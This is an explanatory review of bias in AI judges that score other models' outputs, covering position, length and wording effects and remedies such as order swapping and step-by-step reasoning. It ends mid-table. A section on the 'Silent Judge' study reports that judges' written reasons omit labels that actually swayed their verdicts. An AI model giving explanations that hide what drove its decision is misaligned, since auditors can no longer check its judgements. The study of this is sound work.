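# Step-by-step reasoning and debate as remedies for prompt-induced bias in AI judges

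## How AI judges work and how their biases are measured

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models. Developers use AI judges because many questions people ask chatbots have no single right answer that a program can check, and because human raters are slow and expensive. But a judge's verdicts can depend on things unrelated to quality. For example, a judge may pick whichever of two answers comes first in the prompt. Its verdicts can also change with the length of the answers, or when its instructions are reworded without changing their meaning.

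Prompt-induced biases are changes in the verdict caused by how the material is presented rather than by its quality. To reduce them, researchers often propose making the judge write out its reasoning before it decides, or having several copies of a model debate the verdict. Testing either remedy requires measuring how much bias there was at the start, which is hard because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same.

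### What a judge receives and returns

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote prompts that later studies still copy or adapt. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the user's question and two answers labeled A and B. It is instructed to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a verdict in a fixed format (A, B, or C for a tie). A script extracts the letter. In single-answer scoring, the judge sees only one answer, writes a similar explanation, and then rates the answer from 1 to 10.

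The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as models are added. Ten models make 45 pairs for every question, and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring needs only one call per answer, but as Zheng and colleagues point out, it can miss a small difference that a direct comparison would catch, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes. Scripts can also fail to extract the verdict letter from a judge's response. In a pilot, Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that the script could not read about 24% of the verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and switched to an interface that forces the model to fill in a verdict field.

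The 2023 instruction also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, but with that prompt GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 65% of a set of very similar answer pairs. The two other judges in the test did worse. The exact prompt still matters enough that *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) defines a judge as the combination of a model and a prompt template. By that definition, the same model under two different instructions is two different judges.

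### Uses and common datasets

The most visible use of AI judges is in leaderboards. The judge either scores each model's answers or compares them with those of a fixed baseline model, and the leaderboard ranks the models on the results. Judges also supply preference labels for training, marking which of two answers a model should learn to produce more often. A judge that favors padded answers would therefore train the model to pad. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) describes judges used in safety review, which read a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then return "safe" or "unsafe".

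Four datasets come up repeatedly in tests of judges:

- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, along with about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of answers.
- Arena-Hard has 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. The judge compares each new model's answers with those of one older GPT-4 version.
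- LLMBar has 419 pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal meant to mislead the judge.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one answer marked as chosen and one as rejected.

A dataset's layout can also spoil a test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that RewardBench's data always put the chosen answer in position A, so a judge that always replied "A" would look perfect. They randomised the positions before running any tests.

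### Three biases

Position bias means favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 preferred the first answer and explained that it was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. When they reversed the order, GPT-4 preferred the other answer and gave the same reason. Both explanations read well, so remedies that rely on more explanation may produce convincing reasons for a judgment that is still biased.

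Verbosity bias means favouring a longer answer whose extra length adds nothing. To test for it, the same researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list before the original. For example, one answer listed two steps of the central dogma of molecular biology, and the padded version listed each step twice. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version, or at least failed the test, in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

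Wording sensitivity is a change in an AI judge's verdicts when someone rephrases its instructions without changing what they ask. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for this one problem, pairs "Is this statement factually correct?" with "Is the following statement accurate?" Both versions present the same statement and ask for a yes or no. If the verdict differs between them, it depends partly on the phrasing.

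### Order swapping

The standard check for position bias, which is also the simplest remedy, is to show the judge each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time, and combine the two verdicts using a rule. Most studies use the conservative rule that Zheng and colleagues proposed, in which an answer wins only if it wins in both orders. The label "A" refers to whichever answer comes first, so a judge that picks the same answer both times will return A in one order and B in the other.

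| Original order | Reversed order | What happened | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | The same answer won twice | That answer wins |
| B | A | The same answer won twice | That answer wins |
| C | C | Two ties | Tie |
| A | A | The first slot won twice | Tie |
| B | B | The second slot won twice | Tie |
| A or B | C | A win in one order only | Tie |

Order swapping doubles the number of calls and does not show which answer is better in the bottom three rows. It replaces a verdict that depended on order with a tie, which avoids favoring an answer because of its position but may be wrong, since one answer could deserve to win. Zheng and colleagues mention an alternative that needs only one call per pair, which is to assign positions at random. Over many pairs, the advantage of the first slot then falls on both models about equally. Any single verdict remains as biased as before,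 so random assignment suits a leaderboard better than a pipeline that acts on each verdict.

### Altering prompts on purpose

Order is easy to reverse. Other biases call for someone to write altered material, and Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this in a framework named CALM. They write the judge's prompt as P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂), for the instruction, the question and the two responses, and its verdict as y = LLM(P). An alteration changes one part of the prompt, giving P̂, and the judge runs again:

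y = LLM(P), ŷ = LLM(P̂)

If y and ŷ differ, the alteration may have changed the verdict. The alteration must not change whether the answers are correct, since a different verdict would then be justified.

CALM covers twelve biases and has a procedure for testing each. It tests for position bias by swapping the answers. For verbosity bias, GPT-4o lengthens an answer without going beyond its original scope. In one example, a terse dot product calculation becomes a wordy paragraph with the same result, 11. To test deference to authority, the model makes up a book citation and attaches it to an answer. To test deference to the majority, CALM adds a line to the instruction claiming that 90% of people believe the first response is better.

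CALM's tests also use different material. Ye and colleagues ran the position test on 439 pairs from preference datasets, where the two answers are often close in quality. They ran the verbosity test on 500 factual and mathematical questions, each with one fairly good answer and one worse one. Using these questions helps to keep quality fixed while length varies, but the clear gap in quality, which the position pairs often lack, also makes the verdict harder to change. Comparing CALM's figures for length and order therefore can't show that length does less harm.

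### Counting the changes

The plainest measure is the consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after a change that should not matter. For N items,

consistency rate = (1/N) Σ 1(yᵢ = ŷᵢ)

where the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the original and altered verdicts match and 0 if they do not. After an order swap, the second verdict first has to be translated back from slots to answers. One naming trap: Ye and colleagues call this quantity the "robustness rate" and keep "consistency rate" for repeated runs of the identical prompt.

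A consistency rate leaves out the direction of the changes. For that, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built sets of 50 pairs on which an unbiased judge ought to declare a tie, and computed a signed score:

b = P(prefers target) − P(prefers non-target)

The target is the answer the bias would favour, such as the longer one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall lean. If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, the shorter in 10, and calls 10 ties, then b = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The sign matters because judges do not all lean the same way. In Soumik's test of length, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a mild preference for the shorter answer.

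These measurements are valid only if the two answers in each pair really deserve a tie. An answer padded to almost three times its length is arguably worse than the original, so a judge that marks it down may be right. The pairs used to measure position bias do deserve a tie, because their two answers were identical, but this makes the test very easy. Soumik found scores of 0.04 or less across five judges and called position bias negligible. However, Zheng and colleagues had already seen judges in 2023 return a tie for identical answers and then fail on answers that were only similar. Norman and colleagues found less reassuring results with real MT-Bench answers. Across 21 judges, the share of wins for the answer shown first differed from one half by between 0.002 and 0.192.

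An average lean can hide position effects, since a pull towards the first slot on some questions cancels a pull towards the second on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance, yet 24 of the 29 questions individually showed a significant position effect. A consistency rate, in turn, can hide the direction of the lean. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges* (a different work from Soumik's, with the same main title), found that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both had a consistency of 0.70 on MT-Bench when the answer order was swapped. Claude's inconsistent verdicts leaned clearly towards the second answer, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's came close to balancing out. Measuring the effect of order on a judge therefore requires both the average lean and the consistency rate.

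### Telling bias from noise

An AI judge run twice on the same prompts will often change some of its verdicts. The share that changes is called the test-retest disagreement. Part of it comes from temperature, the setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, but some remains even at temperature zero. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at that setting and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. The suspected causes are the ways cloud services batch and route requests, though the experiment did not isolate them.

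So a flip after an alteration is not yet evidence of bias. Weng and colleagues subtract the noise:

excess flip rate = flip rate after the change − flip rate on an identical rerun

Bellibatlu and colleagues use the same subtraction with agreement in place of flips.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, and 20 verdicts flip when the order is reversed. The consistency rate is 0.80, but some of those flips may be random. If 15 verdicts also flip when the same judge sees the same 100 prompts again unchanged, the excess is 5, so only about a quarter of the original flips can be attributed to order. Even that may overstate the effect of order. If the two counts were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, as large as the difference itself.

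Real judges come close to this example. In CALM's position test, GPT-4-Turbo changed 18.2% of its verdicts after the swap and 14.4% on an identical rerun. ChatGPT changed 43.4% after the swap and 9.4% on the rerun, so order clearly caused most of its changes. Without the rerun, both judges would have looked biased, ChatGPT more so.

The subtraction is also flawed because it can hide an order effect. For example, a judge might choose between two answers effectively at random in the original order but always pick the first one shown when the order is reversed. Order has a large effect here, but the verdict flips half the time on reversal and half the time on an identical rerun, so the excess is zero. For this kind of reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret any result from a judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, which would exclude the judge in the worked example,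 at 85%.

Rerunning the judge in both orders fixes some of this. Say the judge picks a given answer with probability p in the original order and p′ in the reversed order, with no ties and independent calls. The chance that its pick changes when the order is reversed is p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). The chance that its pick changes when it is rerun in the same order, averaged over the two orders, is p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′). The first chance minus the second is (p − p′)², which is zero only when order makes no difference. In the coin-toss case, this difference is 0.25.

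Noise distorts signed measures in the other direction. Wei and colleagues model it as a probability q that the judge's underlying decision gets reversed at random, which they call flipping noise. If Z is the verdict that researchers observe and X the one underneath, then

P(X correct) = (P(Z correct) − q) / (1 − 2q)

Position bias can be defined as the judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first minus its accuracy when that answer comes second. Suppose the observed accuracies are 0.80 and 0.70, and each verdict has a 0.10 chance of flipping at random in either order. Correcting for these flips gives accuracies of 0.875 and 0.75, which raises the bias from 0.10 to 0.125. Random flips therefore make a judge look less biased by this measure, but more biased when bias is measured by how often the verdict changes after the answers are swapped. Two studies of the same judge could disagree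 only because they used different measures.

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 for test-retest reliability, about as reproducible as judges get, but had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. It favored the answer in one slot in about 69% of comparisons, whereas a judge unaffected by order would have favored each slot equally often. Reruns reproduced nearly all of these verdicts.

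### Close pairs

Position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found this in a study of 15 judges and more than 150,000 verdicts on MT-Bench and DevBench, a software-development benchmark. When one model's answers were much better than the other's, judges mostly picked the same winner after the answers swapped places, but they became less consistent as the gap narrowed. Prompt length had little effect on position bias.

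Their measurement is partly circular. They took the gap in quality from the judges' own verdicts and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. A judge that flips often therefore pushes the two models towards a draw, which accounts for some of the pattern but probably not all of it. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4's agreement with human voters climb from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between two models widened, and Ye and colleagues found judges easier to sway on the preference data than on the factual data, where the better answer is more obvious. Noise is also concentrated in close comparisons. On the items where Ayyagari's main judge ever wavered, about 40% of repeat verdicts flipped. Neighbouring models on a leaderboard produce many of these close pairs.

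### Consistent and wrong

None of these measures shows whether the verdict is right. A judge that picked the worse answer every time, regardless of answer order, instruction wording or repeated runs, would have a consistency rate of 100% and a test-retest disagreement of zero. Its human agreement, the share of its verdicts that match human labels, would also be zero. Zheng and colleagues found that adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. They kept the plain prompt as their default, partly because they could not tell whether the examples had made the judge more accurate or introduced a new bias.

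Human agreement therefore has to be read alongside consistency, and it has traps too. GPT-4 matched human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons in the 2023 study, slightly above the 81% at which the experts matched each other. Those figures leave out ties. With ties counted, and with order-dependent verdicts treated as ties, GPT-4's agreement falls to 66%. Norman and colleagues prefer Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

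κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. They report that judges with about 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench have a kappa near 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance cannot explain all of it, because with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. The 66% figure would give 0.49, so most of the gap probably arises because the 85% figure leaves out ties.

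Wei and colleagues offer a stricter measure that credits the judge only when it picks the human-preferred answer in both orders. A judge that always replies "A" scores zero, as does one that is always wrong. However, a rule that always picks the longer answer can still score well. Its choice never changes under order swapping, rewording or a rerun. In the MT-Bench votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues draw on, people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons, so the rule would score around 70% even on the strict measure. Detecting this length bias requires pairs of answers that differ in length but are equal in quality.

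## How reasoning before the verdict changes a judgement

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token based on the prompt and what it has already written, and it cannot change earlier tokens. So a judge's verdict depends on its explanation when the explanation comes first, but not when it comes afterwards.

Write P for the prompt, r for the written reasons and v for the verdict. A judge that decides first produces a given output with probability

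p(v | P) · p(r | v, P)

and a judge that reasons first produces it with probability

p(r | P) · p(v | r, P)

The verdict's term in the first line, p(v | P), does not contain r, so cutting the output off right after the verdict would remove only the explanation. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs the judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict. It relies on the second line, where r comes between the prompt and the verdict.

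This shows that reasons can change a verdict, but not that they improve it. The reasons also depend on P, which includes the order and length of the answers. A judge that leans towards the first answer may open its explanation by praising that answer, and the slanted explanation then leads to the verdict. A judge that decides first has still processed the whole prompt before giving its verdict, which may be enough for an easy pair. The distinction between deciding first and reasoning first is even less clear for reasoning models, because a verdict at the top of the visible answer may follow pages of hidden reasoning.

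Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured the same judge's verdicts on the same pairs of answers in two ways. First, they recorded which verdict letter the model rated likelier as its first token. Second, they let the model write, usually up to 500 tokens, and recorded the verdict it ended on. The prompt asked for a single character, but some judges would have started reasoning anyway, and in those cases the two methods gave different results. On 924 such pairs, all from small Qwen3 models, the forced first-token verdict changed 89.7% of the time when the answers swapped places, while the written-out verdict changed 47.5% of the time. Nearly all of the forced verdicts that changed had favoured whichever answer came first.

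Writing out the reasoning clearly stopped the judge from always choosing the first option. But 47.5% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and both readings were also near chance in accuracy on these pairs. Reasoning seems to have replaced a fixed preference for the first option with nearly random choices, which are less biased but not much more useful.

In the same experiment, a judge sometimes opened with one letter and then argued for the other. Qwen3-4B did this on 15 of 271 pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B on none of 300. In these cases, a script that reads only the opening letter records a verdict that the judge's explanation contradicts. Such cases are rare, either because the first letter usually matches what the judge would have concluded by reasoning first, or because the judge fits its explanation to the letter it has already given. The counts alone cannot distinguish between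 these two possibilities.

### Explanation first or verdict first

Prompts for judges differ in what they ask for before the verdict:

| Variant | What the judge writes, in order | What the verdict can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, then explain | Verdict, reasons | The prompt alone |
| Reason, then decide | Reasons, verdict | Reasons about these particular answers |
| Criteria first | Criteria or steps, then the verdict, with or without reasons | A yardstick set down in advance |
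| Reference answer first | The judge's own answer, reasons, verdict | A solution to compare the answers with |

In early work, AI judges commonly gave their verdict before explaining it. The template that Zheng and colleagues used to evaluate their chatbot Vicuna asked GPT-4 to print two scores on the first line and explain them underneath. Their MT-Bench prompt put the explanation first, but the older layout is still in use. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), a paper about combining models, uses GPT-4o to judge answers with much the same wording and the scores first. An explanation written after the scores may help a human reader, but it cannot help the judge choose them.

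Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, made the token-order argument against the Vicuna template and turned it round, so that the judge wrote its "evaluation evidence" before the scores. They then went further with multiple evidence calibration. The judge writes k separate explanations, each followed by its own scores, and the scores are averaged. To deal with order as well, they ran the judge with the answers in both positions. The final score for an answer R is

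CS_R = Σᵢ (Sᵢ + S′ᵢ) / 2k

where Sᵢ and S′ᵢ are its scores in the first and second positions, and i runs from 1 to k.

The test used 80 questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B. Three of the researchers labelled each pair a win, tie or loss, and the majority label counted as correct.

| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first | 52.7% | 44.4% |
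| Explanation first | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, 3 samples | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Explanation first, 6 samples | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, 3 samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |

Every step helps both judges slightly. Explaining first gives GPT-4 a gain of three questions out of 80, and ChatGPT a gain of six or seven. The labellers themselves matched the majority only 71.7% of the time on average. The last two rows both use six samples, and splitting them between the two orders did slightly better than using them all on one order. On this evidence, extra reasoning can't replace order swapping.

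The largest effect in the study was on position bias. When ChatGPT gave scores first, its verdicts conflicted on 82.5% of pairs after the answers were swapped, compared with 35.0% when it wrote three explanations before scoring and the scores were averaged. Because both the order of writing and the averaging changed, the drop cannot be attributed to reasoning alone. When Wang, Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to name the better answer instead of scoring both, the same treatment reduced the conflict rate only from 50.0% to 42.5%. Much of the larger drop therefore seems to reflect the unusually high conflict rate when ChatGPT gave scores first.

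### Criteria first

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), another early proposal, uses "chain of thought" in a different sense, to mean evaluation steps that the model writes from a task description and a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary. For coherence, the steps were to find the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The prompt for every summary then included these steps and ended with a form that asked only for scores.

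The model writes its steps before it sees any summary, and it writes nothing about the summary it is scoring. By the token-order argument, the score can draw on a written procedure but not on written reasons about that summary. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, the steps raised the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings only slightly, from 0.500 to 0.514. This comparison does not test step-by-step reasoning, since the judge did no reasoning about individual summaries in either condition.

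Criteria can also be specific to the question. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue that judges are inconsistent partly because they have no fixed standard for a given question, so their criteria shift from one pair of answers to the next, which the paper calls situational preference. When judges wrote a rubric for the question, verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped fell by 16.1%. Contradictions across a set of answers, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, fell by 11.0%. Deeper reasoning brought only a minor improvement.

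After a cut of that size, a judge that had been inconsistent on a quarter of pairs would still be inconsistent on about a fifth. These figures also measure only consistency, so we can't tell from them whether the rubrics were any good.

### Reference answer first

For questions with a right answer, the judge can solve the problem itself before it looks for mistakes. Zheng and colleagues tried this because the answers in the prompt kept misleading GPT-4 into accepting wrong solutions to elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately.

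One experiment tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, each with answers from two weak models. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, making 20 trials, and a trial counted as a failure if it called an incorrect answer correct. It failed 14 trials with the default prompt and 6 with a prompt that told it to solve the problem before grading. It failed 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and its solution was pasted into the judging prompt as a reference.

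The middle condition, called chain of thought, is easy to misread because the default prompt already asked for an explanation before the verdict. The experiment had no condition without reasoning, so the drop from 14 to 6 is the benefit of solving the problem over merely commenting on the answers.

In many cases, the solve-first judge's own solution contained exactly the same mistake as the answers it was about to grade. In the notation above, its working r depended on a prompt P that already contained the wrong answers. The separate call removes those answers from P, so the judge can't copy them. With only 20 trials, the difference between 6 failures and 3 could easily be chance, but the copying is a reason to expect a real difference.

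Some prompts still use the weaker design. *PopAlign* (2024) instructs GPT-4 to write its own answer "before judging any answers", in a prompt that supplies both answers from the start. Neither design helps as much with open questions. The judge's own travel blog post shows only one way to write one, and a judge that compares other posts with it may reward those that resemble it. On maths questions, a wrong reference can also mislead the judge by making a correct answer look like a mistake.

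### How reasoning narrows the scores

Before a judge prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Most pipelines keep only the most likely one, known as the mode, and throw the rest away. Liu and colleagues proposed keeping the mean instead:

score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) · sᵢ

where p(sᵢ) is the probability of the score sᵢ. They had noticed that one digit, often the 3 on a five-point scale, tends to dominate, and that whole-number scores produce many ties. GPT-4 did not reveal its probabilities at the time, so they ran it 20 times on each item and counted.

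A made-up example shows what the mode loses. Suppose a judge scores two short stories separately on a scale from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 3.90 |
| Story B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 3.35 |

The most likely score is 5 for both A and B, so a pipeline that uses the mode reports a tie. A's mean is 0.55 higher because the judge gives much more weight to the possibility that B is poor.

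Now suppose the judge writes an explanation before scoring B, and half of the explanations it might write focus on B's vivid opening and half on its muddled ending. After the first kind, the probabilities for scores 1 to 5 are 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.75, with a mean of 4.55. After the second kind, they are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, with a mean of 2.15. The average of these two distributions is exactly the row for B in the table. But the judge writes only one explanation, so B either gets 4.55 and beats A comfortably or gets 2.15 and loses badly.

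*G-VEval* (2024), a method for scoring image and video captions, has the general form of this average:

p(i) = Σⱼ p(i | Rⱼ) · p(Rⱼ)

where Rⱼ is one of the possible explanations and i is a score. A standard identity then splits the variance of the score s in two:

Var(s) = E[Var(s | R)] + Var(E[s | R])

For story B this comes to 2.53 = 1.09 + 1.44. The first part is the uncertainty that remains after the judge has written an explanation, and the second is the disagreement between explanations. A single run doesn't show the second part, which here is more than half of the total. When the likely explanations all lead to about the same score, the second part is near zero and one explanation is enough, as *G-VEval* reports for captions. Sampling several explanations, as in multiple evidence calibration, reveals some of the disagreement.

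In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether this narrowing reduces accuracy. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained specifically for judging). Each judge gave verdicts with and without a short explanation first, on RewardBench and on the MT-Bench comparisons where the human voters were unanimous. It scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, scored two answers in the same prompt, or chose the better of two. Picking the correct winner earned one point, and a tie earned half a point.

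When GPT-4o rated single answers on RewardBench, reasoning narrowed the standard deviation of its score from about 0.8 points to 0.3, after conversion to the nine-point scale. Using the mean as the final score worked better than using the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. With the mean, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of the 40 scoring cases (four judges, two ways of scoring and five test sets).

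When the judges had to choose between two answers, the small models showed the opposite pattern. These are the accuracies on MT-Bench, using the mean:

| Judge | Scoring one answer, with reasoning | Scoring one answer, without | Choosing between two, with reasoning | Choosing between two, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% | 81.5% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
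| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 74.0% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 72.1% | 81.6% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute the split to difficulty. Comparing two texts is harder for a small model than rating one, so in comparisons the gain from reasoning outweighs the loss from narrowing. That fits most of the table but does not fully explain Prometheus's drop to 33.4%. Random guessing would score around 50%, so a score this low means Prometheus systematically named the worse answer. A mix-up over labels or output format seems a more likely cause than a lack of reasoning.

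Reasoning before the verdict makes little difference for GPT-4o. Without it, the model's accuracy at choosing between two answers fell by 1.4 points on MT-Bench and rose by 1.9 on RewardBench, which is weak support for the paper's advice that large judges should skip the explanation. Reasoning also narrows the spread of probability across possible scores, and how much this hurts depends on how the final score is taken from that spread. For single-answer scoring on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised average accuracy by 6.5 points with the mean but by only 1.4 with the mode. A team that keeps only the printed score loses less from reasoning because it already discards most of the information that reasoning would remove.

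Narrowing also changes the form position bias takes. When GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench answers, the average gap between its verdicts in the two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.086 with reasoning and 0.087 without. The average squared gap was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. With reasoning, the average gap and average squared gap are almost equal, which is possible only if nearly every gap is 0 or 1. GPT-4o therefore gave the same verdict in both orders on most pairs and reversed itself completely on about 8% of them. Without reasoning, more verdicts shifted only partly. After a partial shift, averaging the two orders can still show a preference. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 for the same answer average to 0.65, which still favours it, whereas 1 and 0 average to 0.5, a tie.

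These results come from one reasoning prompt per setting and one explanation per verdict. They also measure accuracy, which is a poor guide to any particular bias. Soumik's comparison of nine strategies measures particular biases. Calculating the mean directly requires token probabilities. OpenAI's interface supplied them for GPT-4o, but only for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. When a provider supplies none, users have to estimate the mean from repeated runs, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4.

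### Explanations that leave out the cause

Zheng and colleagues named scale and explainability as the two main advantages of AI judges. A person can read a judge's written reasons to check whether the judgement was fair, but only if those reasons include whatever influenced the verdict.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested this by adding irrelevant labels. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of long answers to questions on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. They labelled each text with a sentence giving a date, such as 1950 or 2025, or a source, such as a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown author. Then they swapped the labels within each pair without moving the texts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every version at temperature zero and gave a brief reason each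 time.

The table shows how many percentage points more often a judge picked the first text when it carried the row's first label instead of the second.

| Labels exchanged | Dataset | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 / 1950 | ELI5 | 30 | 16 |
| 2025 / 1950 | LitBench | 16 | 4 |
| Human / language model | ELI5 | 4 | 6 |
| Human / language model | LitBench | 16 | 22 |
| Human / unknown | ELI5 | 7 | 3 |
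| Human / unknown | LitBench | 14 | 6 |
| Expert / unknown | ELI5 | 18 | not tested |

With 100 pairs in each cell, the single-digit entries could be noise, so the full ranking of sources that Marioriyad and colleagues draw from them (expert, human, language model, unknown) is less certain than they suggest. The large entries are hard to dismiss as noise. For example, GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 72 times when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42 times when the dates were reversed.

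No explanation in any condition mentioned a label. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness. Most explanations had no reason to mention the label, since it made no difference to most verdicts. But the move from 72 to 42 means that at least 30 ELI5 verdicts depended on the date, and none of their explanations mentioned it. One could defend a preference for newer answers to factual questions, because information goes out of date, but a judge that was reasoning that way could have said so in its explanation.

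The prompt asked these judges for the selected response first and the reason second. By the token-order argument, their explanations could not have influenced the verdicts, which makes it less surprising that the explanations did not reveal the cause. The experiment does not show how often a judge that reasons first would mention the label. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier work by Turpin and colleagues on chain-of-thought reasoning in general, in which models nudged towards an answer produced reasoning that justified it and never mentioned the nudge. Writing the reasons first makes the verdict depend on them, but a cue can still shape the reasons without being mentioned in them.

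An explanation that doesn't mention the label is evidence of a fair verdict only if biased verdicts are less likely than fair ones to come with such an explanation. In this experiment, none of the explanations mentioned the label, whether or not it had decided the verdict, so an auditor could not have identified the biased verdicts by reading them. Swapping the labels and running the judge again did reveal the label's effect.

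Explanations still help readers check a judge's claims. If a judge writes that answer A gets the second step of a calculation wrong, a reader can check that step. Checking is harder when a bias resembles a legitimate criterion. The MT-Bench prompt lists level of detail among the qualities to reward, so a judge that prefers a padded answer can accurately call it "more detailed". The reader has to reread both answers to find out whether the extra detail was useful.

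## What step-by-step prompting does to order, length and formatting bias

A judge's explanation rarely reveals a bias, so researchers test whether reasoning helps by changing the prompt and comparing the verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, gives the common advice to require a detailed rationale before the verdict because this makes the judge rely less on the order of the answers. In the broadest test of that advice, Soumik's comparison of nine ways to reduce bias, step-by-step reasoning weakened some judges' preference for formatted text but not their preference for length. Average position bias was almost zero to begin with, so reasoning had little room to reduce it.

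### The prompts and the answer pairs

The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. Soumik, who worked alone, ran them between April and June 2025, and newer models from these four companies may behave differently. The main results cover five of the nine strategies:

| Strategy | What the judge does | Calls per pair |
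|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Gives a verdict with reasons, following minimal instructions | 1 |
| Step by step | Writes an explicit analysis before the verdict | 1 |
| Rubric | Scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, and gives a separate verdict | 1 |
| Order swapping | Judges the pair in both orders; a disagreement becomes a tie | 2 |
| Combined | Reasons step by step and fills in the rubric, in both orders; a disagreement becomes a tie | 2 |

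The experiment compares a baseline prompt that already asks loosely for an explanation with one that requires analysis before the verdict. The comparison could therefore understate the effect of reasoning on a judge that would otherwise give only a letter as its verdict.

Each judge evaluated the same 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 pairs from LLMBar. Soumik also built controlled pairs, most of which should be judged a tie, and scored each judge's bias on them from −1 to 1.

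### Order

On pairs of identical answers, no judge's lean exceeded 0.04 with the baseline prompt. Order mattered more on real MT-Bench answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs that ended in a tie.

| Judge | Baseline, one order | Baseline, both orders | Step by step, one order | Combined, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5 | 32.8 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 | 13.5 | 3.0 | 15.5 |
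| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 21.2 | 10.5 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 16.8 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 16.3 |

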